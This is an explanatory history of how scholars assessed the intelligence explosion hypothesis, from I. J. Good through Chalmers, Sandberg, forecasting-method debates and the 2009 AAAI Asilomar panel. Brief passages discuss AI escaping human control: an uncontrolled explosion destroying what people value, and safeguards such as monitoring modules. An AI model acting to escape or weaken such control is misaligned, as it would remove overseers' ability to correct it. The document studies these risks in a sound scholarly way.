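# How researchers came to assess the possibility of an intelligence explosion

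## How a speculative idea became a research question

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence far beyond the human level, caused by machines designing better machines. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965. For about forty years afterwards, people discussed it mainly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. Between about 2005 and 2013, computer scientists, philosophers and economists began to study how likely such an event was and what it would depend on, using panels, surveys, probability models, growth equations and formal arguments.

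### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than human engineers can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

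Good's argument depends heavily on his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which already includes being better than people at designing machines. He did not explain why such a machine could design one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied this step in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that a designer better than people can design a machine better than any that people can design. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine can therefore design one better than itself, and similar reasoning applies to its successor.

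Even so, a series of improvements does not necessarily lead to an explosion. If each generation gained half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach twice the first gain, however many generations followed. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) described two opposing pressures on the pace of improvement: better AI can do more AI research, but researchers of any kind tend to find the easiest improvements first. Good did not discuss how these pressures would balance.

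Good's argument also starts from a machine that already far surpasses people. To get there from a machine that merely equals them, he relied on a guess about cost. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in August 1962 that building a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because having children is an easier way to produce a human brain. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable", without giving a calculation, that the machine could be made ultraintelligent for double the cost.

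Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already wrote of an "explosion" that would follow once a machine was good enough to design a better one, and would lead to either Utopia or the extermination of the human race. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how this might happen. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a small percentage more, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had yet happened in any science. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also acknowledged that machine intelligence might have an upper limit, though he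 thought this unlikely.

By 1965 I. J. Good was more cautious about the date, calling it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument about what would follow if such a machine existed doesn't depend on when it is built.

### Two levels and a process

Human-level AI is AI that matches people across a broad range of intellectual tasks, but writers have defined it more or less strictly. Chalmers required only that a system be at least as intelligent as an average human. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in their chapter of Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), required it to match or exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, fell well short of their definition because it could not, for example, do original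 science.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the most capable humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Chalmers suggested that "far" should mean a gap at least as large as the one between a mouse and the most intelligent human. Good's ultraintelligent machine is an early version of this idea.

An intelligence explosion is the hypothesized process that would take AI from human level to superintelligence. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. AI could reach either level without an explosion. It might stay near human level for a long time, or it might become superintelligent slowly, after decades of ordinary human research. A survey that asks only when human-level AI will arrive therefore does not address whether an explosion would follow.

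### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The popular name for the idea, "technological singularity", has a separate origin. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to John von Neumann, in which he recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted this remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and pointed out that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress, not of superhuman minds. The term has remained a loose label for several ideas, including the intelligence explosion.

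Vinge applied the word "singularity" to machines cleverer than people in a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the piece as his "first in-print fling" at the subject. In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he compares the arrival of greater intelligences to the centre of a black hole. He was complaining partly as a novelist, because nobody could write a realistic story about an interstellar future if such minds were coming soon.

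Ten years later Vinge put the case to a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. This time he quoted Good, extrapolated from the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what people would observe if he was wrong, either because single neurons compute far more than most people believed or because the philosophical critics of machine intelligence were right. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed to sustain the trend. The intelligence explosion would then never begin. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) kept to the same dates.

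The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a much larger public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Advocates like him rely more on the general acceleration of technology than on Good's mechanism. Eden and colleagues reconstruct their argument in four steps: technological progress has long been accelerating; there are good reasons to expect the acceleration to last several more decades; if it does, it will radically transform bodies, minds, societies and economies; so the transformation is likely. Kurzweil put it at around 2045. Someone could accept this argument and still doubt that machines will improve themselves explosively, or find Good persuasive while distrusting Kurzweil's trend curves, because the two arguments need different evidence. Readers who met them together in a popular book might easily miss this difference.

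### Outside the universities

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that discussion of the idea had taken place largely outside academia, in internet forums, popular media and books, and workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute. Good was an eminent academic and published in a scholarly series, *Advances in Computers*, but on Chalmers's account his article went largely unappreciated at the time. Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. Vinge first wrote about the idea in a popular magazine. Much of the debate that would normally fill journals took place by email. In September 1998, for instance, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent about two weeks debating Vinge's singularity with him on the Extropians mailing list. Among other things, they discussed whether humans could understand posthumans at all.

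Chalmers suggested that the idea's speculative flavour had perhaps put academics off. He did list six academic discussions by four writers over twenty years, from the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* in 1988 to a 2008 article by the economist Robin Hanson. Muehlhauser and Salamon compiled a longer list, which starts with Alan Turing in 1950 and includes the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky (1984) and Ray Solomonoff (1985). Some distinguished people had therefore taken the subject seriously, but a handful of works spread over decades did not amount to a field. A doctoral student who wanted to work on the question around 2000 would have had few places to do so.

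### Who took it up

Chalmers's list of exceptions includes a 1998 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised one-off symposiums on the prospect of superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and Stanford in 2000. Two organisations gave the subject some continuity: the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, which Bostrom led, and the Singularity Institute in California, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

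The Singularity Institute's stated aim was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, so its staff had already decided that the possibility deserved serious attention. But they did not claim to know when the explosion would happen, and they wanted "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". Yudkowsky and colleagues called for models of AI growth that drew on economics, game theory, evolutionary analysis and computer security, and for better ways to forecast with probabilities and pool expert opinion. They conceded that the institute was too small to do the research alone, and it hoped to get other people started.

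At least one academic assessment of the intelligence explosion grew directly out of the non-academic circles that Chalmers described. The Singularity Summit, an annual conference, met in San Francisco in 2007, where the computer scientist Steve Omohundro spoke on the nature of self-improving AI. Chalmers acknowledges in his paper that an invitation to the 2009 meeting in New York prompted him to think further about the subject. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, called Chalmers's paper the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal.

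In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* for Oxford University Press. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute wrote two of its chapters, one on AI as both a positive and a negative factor in global risk and the other on cognitive biases that may distort people's judgement of such risks. The book brought the topic to readers who would never have joined a mailing list.

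Researchers then took up the subject at conferences. At the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in July 2009, Shulman gave a paper on arms control and intelligence explosions, and Salamon and four co-authors presented another with a title about moving AI futurism from storytelling to probability distributions. The Foresight Institute later published a notice, *Technological singularity and acceleration studies call for papers*, for a conference track on "systematic attempts" to understand how likely these projections were, to be chaired by a computer scientist.

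### The 2012 volume, and what its editors meant by assessment

In 2012, Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses: A Scientific and Philosophical Assessment*, edited by the computer scientist Amnon Eden and three philosophers. In *The Singularity Hypothesis*, their call for essays, Eden, Søraker and Moor complained that much of what people heard about the singularity came from fiction, popular depictions and "apocalyptic propaganda". They promised peer review and asked contributors to examine the evidence and say what empirical content the hypothesis had.

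The editors wanted authors to restate the hypothesis as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture", and sent them fifteen questions. The questions included what exactly the hypothesis claims, whether and how evidence could refute it, what is accelerating and by which measure, what conditions are necessary and sufficient for an intelligence explosion, and how likely one is. The editors noted that existing accounts disagreed about the singularity's causes and timescale, and even about whether it was an event or a period. They thought this disagreement cast doubt on whether the notion was coherent.

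Four of the twenty chapters argue that a singularity of machine superintelligence is probable or at least plausible, and six come under the heading "Skepticism". The rest concern the values of future machines and the enhancement of human minds. The sceptics raised different objections. Theodore Modis argued that technological growth follows S-curves, which look exponential for a while and then flatten. Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors compared belief in the singularity to the kind of religious faith that rejects evidence and reason. Many chapters, on both sides of the question, include a short reply from a critic. Hanson comments on Muehlhauser and Salamon, and Vinge and Kurzweil both answer Modis.

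Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter is a fair example of how researchers assessed the idea in practice. It grew out of *The Intelligence Explosion*, an abstract in which Salamon and Bostrom (2011) promised to set out the assumptions behind an explosion, the evidence for them and why an explosion matters. The finished chapter divides the subject into separate claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100; that, if it comes, there is a good chance an explosion will carry AI vastly beyond the human level; and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

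The paper begins by stating that its argument does not assume that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) will continue, that intelligent machines will be conscious, or that AI progress will speed up. It also avoids detailed stories about the future, because a story with many steps is improbable even when each step is likely. It then defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve preferred outcomes efficiently across many domains.

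Separating the claims this way lets a critic dispute one without disputing the others. Chalmers gave the same reason for putting his own argument into premises, saying that opponents can see which one they must deny and what denying it would commit them to. The philosopher David Thorstad later took this approach in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, where he rejects the growth assumptions behind the idea as scientifically implausible.

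In their summary, Muehlhauser and Salamon described the chances as "substantial" and "good" but gave no numbers. Two readers who put the chance of an explosion at 10 per cent and at 60 per cent could both agree with the summary without realising that they disagreed with each other. Muehlhauser and Salamon still defended trying to forecast, pointing out that a funder who declines to pay for AI safety research has in effect already made a prediction about when AI will arrive.

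## Why the question was hard to assess

### Nine meanings of one word

Researchers had to decide what they were estimating before they could replace words like "substantial" and "good" with numbers. Anders Sandberg's 2010 paper *An overview of models of technological singularity* listed nine meanings of "technological singularity" that he had found in the literature, with some of the people who used them.

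| Meaning | The claim | Proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves, in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
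| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces minds smarter than human ones | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Vernor Vinge |
| Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance one in which AI succeeds humanity | Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings higher payoffs and more instability, until a crisis comes | Sornette, West |
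| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and begins to slow | the Extropian FAQ, Theodore Modis |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite within a finite time | few, if any |

Many writers mix these meanings, and Vinge's 1993 essay alone uses several. Sandberg thought three groups of meanings mattered most: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Writers also disagreed about whether the change would happen inside one small group or across the whole economy, and whether it would happen at the speed of computers or at the pace of past historical change.

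Two people who both "believe in the singularity" could therefore expect opposite things. Kurzweil expects technology to keep accelerating, while Modis uses the word for the point at which growth begins to slow. Some critics also took the word to imply that some quantity must go to infinity, so they dismissed the whole subject as physically impossible. Their objection applies only to infinite progress, which almost nobody defends.

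Evidence for accelerating change need not support an intelligence explosion. Moore's law is good evidence that computing hardware improved exponentially, but because people designed the chips, it cannot show how fast a machine would improve its own design or whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last. The chance of an explosion depends on both. Machines could also become superintelligent without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a case in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate, passes through the fairly narrow human range and keeps going. Evidence that AI progress is merely steady would therefore count against Kurzweil's claim of accelerating change, but not against the possibility of superintelligence.

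Recent estimates of AI risk have the same problem. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a single probability of extinction is informative only when its time horizon, assumptions and the outcome it refers to are clear, and two estimates may differ because they concern different circumstances.

### Nothing to count

No intelligence explosion has ever happened, so forecasters can't estimate its likelihood from past cases, the way a car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they can estimate how often a large one should hit because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use both cases in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* to show that AI forecasters have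 neither a set of similar past events nor a trustworthy theory to use instead.

Forecasters usually resort to extending a trend, but a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. World population followed a hyperbolic curve until the 1970s, with growth speeding up so sharply that the total would have become infinite at a definite date. Then people began to have fewer children, and population fell below the curve. A forecaster who extended the curve in 1960 would have been badly wrong despite having a long run of data.

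In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) thought that trends in AI could easily break for the same reason. The problem is worse for an intelligence explosion than for most forecasts, because Good's argument is about what happens once machines do the research, and every past trend in computing comes from a time when people did it. Progress could then be much faster than the old trend, or about the same if people remain necessary in some way that nobody has noticed.

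Some researchers looked for looser precedents. Salamon and Bostrom began their case for an intelligence explosion with "precedents for radical speed-ups", and Rayhawk and colleagues cited analysts who compare the impact of human-level AI with that of human language or the industrial revolution. Such cases show that the pace of change can shift abruptly, but they provide very little evidence about whether AI would cause the next shift. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that past breakthroughs offer qualitative insights, but they deny that anyone can learn from the industrial revolution how likely superintelligent AI is.

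### Whether such probabilities mean anything

A critic may say that a "30 per cent chance" of an intelligence explosion has no meaning because there are no past cases to count. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest modern version of this objection. They write about the risk that AI will cause human extinction, but much of their reasoning also applies here, because one of the main uncertainties in forecasts of that risk is whether superintelligent AI will be developed. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They call probabilities for AI risk "feelings dressed up as numbers" because there are no past cases and no theory to base them on, which leaves only judgement.

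In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament in which AI experts and forecasting specialists spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, and a quarter of the specialists gave figures close to zero.

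A good track record does not settle whom to believe, either. Someone who predicts elections well has not shown any skill at predicting superintelligence. For very rare events, even a long record of relevant forecasts would be of little use. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never states a figure below 1 per cent. They calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts before the better forecaster was 95 per cent likely to be ahead. Rarity is less of a problem for an intelligence explosion, because few people who take the idea seriously put its probability anywhere near one in a million, but success at predicting other kinds of events still does not show skill at predicting this one.

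The best-known reply from the period is in the *Frequently Asked Questions* of The Uncertain Future, a 2009 web model that asked users for their own probabilities. The FAQ observes that a person crossing a road looks left and right for cars but does not look up for falling anvils, and so has judged cars more probable without any statistics on anvils. People can rank unprecedented events in the same way. A human colony on Mars is more likely than one on Neptune, which is more likely than a colony of badgers on Neptune. Anyone who can make these comparisons must have some information, even if it comes from rough analogies and theory.

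On this view, a probability describes the betting odds a person would accept, meaning how much they would risk for a given reward. These odds must also obey the rules of probability, because someone whose odds break them can lose money whatever happens, which is known as a Dutch book. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion this century and a 60 per cent chance of there being none. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the explosion happens, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. If they buy both, they spend $1.20 and collect one dollar either way.

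This reply shows that the numbers have a meaning, but not that they are well founded. One person can put the chance of an explosion at 1 per cent and another at 90 per cent, and neither will be open to a Dutch book as long as each person's other odds are consistent with that figure. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept everything about anvils and still object that no evidence supports the figure.

The two sides partly agree. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's lack of similar past cases is a matter of degree, and so does the essay *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). The essay compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers feared a disaster even though they had no large statistical trials to draw on. It adds that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested expert judgements, and have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. The two sides still disagree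 about how much a government may do on the basis of such a judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting as an academic activity. They worry about burdensome policies, such as restrictions on the open release of AI models, which a government must be able to justify to the people who lose by them.

The downside of acting therefore matters as much as the quality of the estimate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) states a subjective judgement that an intelligence explosion this century is "more likely than not", and recommends preparations that would have little downside if the explosion never came. Someone who thought the true figure was 10 per cent could support most of the same preparations, but a ban on a profitable technology would need much stronger evidence.

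### Stories and chains of steps

Muehlhauser and Salamon had good reason to avoid detailed stories about the future, but readers tend to find such stories convincing. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied the reason, which they called the conjunction fallacy. People judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. The combination can't be more probable, because each event also happens whenever both do.

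Their most famous example is Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The great majority of participants ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". The longer statement cannot be more probable, but it feels more plausible because the extra detail fits her description. Doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics made the same mistake.

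Professional forecasters do this too. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended, and gave an average of 0.47 per cent. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The invasion supplied a cause for the break in relations, which made the break easier to believe.

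People can make the same error with stories about AI. A story might have ten steps: a laboratory builds a program that can do AI research, the program finds a better design, the laboratory has enough chips to run it, no government intervenes, and so on. If each step is 90 per cent likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If each step is 80 per cent likely, it falls to about 11 per cent. A reader who finds each step plausible may therefore believe the whole story, even though it will probably not happen. A sceptic's detailed account of how AI research will stall has the same weakness.

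The probability of each step should be estimated on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. A critic can make almost any forecast look absurd by splitting it into many steps and giving each one a modest probability out of habit. But if the first nine steps have happened, AI research has gone very well, and the tenth may be close to certain.

People also make the opposite error of underrating an outcome that can come about in many ways. Tversky and Kahneman warned that forecasting by scenario favours an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over an equally probable outcome that any of many unlikely events could cause, such as the plan failing. Suppose there are ten independent routes to human-level AI, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. Each will probably fail, and a critic could argue convincingly against each. Yet the chance that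 all ten fail is again about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. Real routes are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. If progress in hardware stopped, for example, a project to simulate the brain and a project to design a mind from first principles would both be set back.

Researchers might reach human-level AI by any of several routes, but three conditions must then all hold for an intelligence explosion to follow: the machines must be good at research, improvements must not become too hard too quickly, and factors outside the software must not hold them back. Forecasters will tend to underestimate the probability of an explosion if they only multiply the probabilities of the required steps, and will overestimate it if they only count the routes.

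According to Rayhawk and colleagues, the best-known futurists mostly described a single future in detail, often with great confidence, while others confidently described different ones. Policymakers who listened to them would overlook the broad category of "everything else". Asking better questions can reduce some errors in people's estimates. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55, 65 per cent of the students gave the second group the higher figure, although it is part of the first. Only 25 per cent did so when asked for numbers out of 100 men. The Uncertain Future was designed in the hope that better questions would also improve forecasts, and it asked users for a separate probability distribution for each component of the forecast.

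### When the argument itself is wrong

Even an expert who avoids these errors can make a mistake elsewhere in the argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The expert supplies only P(X|A), the probability of the event if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a million, that there is a 1 per cent chance the argument is unsound, and that the risk in that case is 10 per cent. The first part of the sum is just under 0.000001, and the second is 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.001. The total is about 0.1 per cent, a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

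Ord and colleagues divided mistakes into three kinds. A theory can be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. A model can leave something out even when the theory is good. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test neglected one reaction, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. People also make slips in calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

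Their main case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the chance of a particular disaster at less than two in a billion for each year that a collider on Long Island ran. The argument needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the stated risk. The argument did contain a flaw, because it relied on the Earth's survival so far, and nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had not survived. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this. They estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, but that estimate could also be wrong if their argument contained an error.

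Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about an argument should make an event less likely as often as more likely. But when the stated probability is tiny, almost any other figure is higher, so doubt raises the total. When the stated probability is close to certainty, as with Good's "unquestionably", doubt lowers it. If his argument has a 30 per cent chance of being unsound, and the explosion would then be only 10 per cent likely, the total is 73 per cent. Doubt would raise the estimate of someone who calls the explosion impossible.

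Ord and colleagues thought the correction hardly mattered for mid-range probabilities, and might turn 10 per cent into 10.001. They had in mind arguments with roughly a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Arguments about the future of AI have no settled theory behind them, and a 40 per cent chance of a serious flaw would not be an outlandish guess. The overall probability would then depend heavily on P(X|not A), the chance of an explosion if the argument is flawed, which the argument itself cannot supply. If the argument implies a 50 per cent chance of an explosion, the overall probability is 32 per cent when P(X|not A) is 5 per cent, and 50 per cent when P(X|not A) is also 50 per cent.

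Narayanan and Kapoor use this point against forecasting. They write that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong, so a forecaster who allows for that possibility must end up guessing. Ord and colleagues concede that they cannot get accurate values, but they need only crude ones to show that nobody should take a one in a billion estimate at face value. Their formula is much better at exposing overconfidence than at producing a forecast. The makers of The Uncertain Future similarly advised users that saying one in a million and later having to raise it to 5 per cent is a terrible mistake, while the reverse is not.

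Independent arguments reduce the risk that one mistake will undermine the whole assessment. Physicists assessing whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole argued that any black hole would decay. They also argued that one that did not decay would be unable to shed its electric charge, and that the danger would then already be evident from stars. Finally, they argued that even a stable, neutral black hole would either grow too slowly to matter or would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument would still rule out some of the danger if the others failed. This is a reason to use surveys, growth models and formal arguments together when assessing an intelligence explosion, provided that they do not all rest on the same assumption.

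### Believers and sceptics

Few people were available to check such arguments. If Chalmers was right that the idea's speculative flavour put academics off, then most of the people who studied it already found it plausible, and those best able to find their mistakes were reluctant to be associated with the subject. Rayhawk and colleagues also expected the size of AI's possible effects to bias both individual judgement and public discussion.

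Both sides could select evidence that suited them. Believers could plot the growth of computing power and leave out the trends that had broken. Sceptics could collect failed predictions of human-level AI and treat every missed date as if it refuted Good's mechanism. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later examined the record of such predictions properly. Sandberg noticed that economists who built growth models often seemed to regard explosive growth as unrealistic and to choose equations that ruled it out. A model built that way can't count as evidence against an explosion.

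Narayanan and Kapoor describe how selection may inflate estimates of AI risk today. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They list only effects that raise estimates, but researchers who fear for their reputation, or whose livelihood depends on AI, may have reasons to give a low estimate.

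Argument does not reliably bring the two sides together either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a study by Field that found AI experts in two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Field traced part of their disagreement to how familiar each expert was with the main ideas in AI safety. In the 2022 tournament, few participants changed their minds even though the organisers offered money for persuading others. Ord and colleagues thought that a wish for either safety or danger could distort a risk model, so they recommended using two teams, one to assess the risk as objectively as it can and one to play devil's advocate.

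## The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's scientific society, asked a group of well-known researchers to consider how AI might change society in the long run. An intelligence explosion was one of the possibilities they discussed. The group was sceptical overall but published very little about why.

### Why AAAI convened the panel

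Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the panel as AAAI's president. In *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024), Horvitz recalls that AI was starting to be used in the real world, and that he wanted the field to take responsibility for its effects on society. He also told The New York Times (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009) that AAAI would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later, "given the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He thought technologists were replacing religion, and compared their ideas with the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will take the faithful up to heaven.

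AAAI asked the panel to consider the nature and timing of possible AI successes, including machines that match or surpass human abilities, and to respond to concerns that people might lose control of them. Its charge to the panel mentioned Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's singularity, Asimov's robot stories and films about machines that escape control. AAAI noted anxieties about AI among scientists and the public, and promised a report on the "myths and potential realities" behind them. It also asked whether researchers needed guidelines and whether policies should constrain what autonomous systems do.

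The panel's co-chairs published their findings in August 2009 in an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). They wrote that some panellists saw a "perception of urgency by non-experts" around the study, and gave as examples Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, recalled that the warnings of risk had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

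The panel therefore had to judge whether an intelligence explosion was likely while also responding to a public debate that its members already thought had gone too far. These tasks can conflict, because Kurzweil was the most visible target, and a strong case against his trend curves would not refute I. J. Good's argument.

### Twenty-five researchers and three subgroups

AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the two chairs. They included Barbara Grosz of Harvard, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Tom Mitchell, who taught machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The panel divided into three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the one on the pace of AI, public concerns and control, which dealt with the intelligence explosion. Milind Tambe's subgroup covered potentially disruptive advances in the shorter term, and David Waltz's covered ethical and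 legal questions.

The members held discussions by email and telephone for several months, then met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, on 21 and 22 February 2009. (The New York Times gave the date as 25 February.) AAAI names 19 of the 25 members as attendees. In July, Horvitz, Selman and six other members were due to present highlights in a one-hour public session at an AI conference in Pasadena. The programme, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists Tambe and Waltz among the speakers but not McAllester, whose subgroup had considered an intelligence explosion.

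### The comparison with 1975

Asilomar was a symbolic choice, because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, a new technique for combining genetic material from different organisms. The biologists had already halted certain experiments because of possible hazards, and their meeting led to guidelines under which the research could continue. Horvitz and Selman admired the biologists' sense of responsibility and hoped to write a report as crisp and readable for the public as theirs.

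The panel's chairs acknowledged that their meeting differed from the biologists' meeting of 1975. The biologists had faced a sudden advance and had a moratorium in place, so they needed to decide quickly whether to resume the halted research. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. The AAAI panel had no such decision to make, and its interim report contains no guidelines like those of 1975.

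In his slides, Selman described another difference between AI and DNA research, one that would remain even if AI progress became fast. The DNA experiments posed an immediate risk to the researchers and the population, and physical containment largely dealt with it. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technology, because self-driving cars and automated trading also need autonomous systems. He saw more promise in building safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate modules that monitor a system while it runs.

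Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, drew a different lesson from it, telling The New York Times that scientists should talk to the public before opposition hardens, as it had over genetically modified food. His advice applied to AI whether or not its risks were similar to those of genetic modification.

### What the interim report concluded

Horvitz and Selman described an intelligence explosion as a process in which computers "one day begin designing computers that are more intelligent than themselves". The panel reviewed earlier writing on the idea and reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems.

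Panellists nevertheless generally agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be worthwhile, because it could reduce unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different classes of accelerating intelligence. They thought technical work on these variants would help show how likely each was and what risks it carried.

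The subgroup recommended telling people and organisations outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to teach the public about the benefits of AI and turn attention towards shorter-term problems that researchers could act on.

The panel recommended reassuring the public before anyone had done the work that some of its own members thought necessary to understand the risk. The two positions can be reconciled, since someone can think every version of an intelligence explosion unlikely without having distinguished between them. But an explosion that takes place over a weekend inside one laboratory would depend on different conditions from one that takes ten years and needs new chip factories, so a reason to doubt the first may not be a reason to doubt the second.

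According to The New York Times, the researchers generally discounted "highly centralized superintelligences" and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet. Good's argument requires neither, since engineers would deliberately build the first machine he described, and its successors could be spread across many places. If these were the main scenarios the panel rejected, it had not yet dealt with the strongest version of the intelligence explosion idea.

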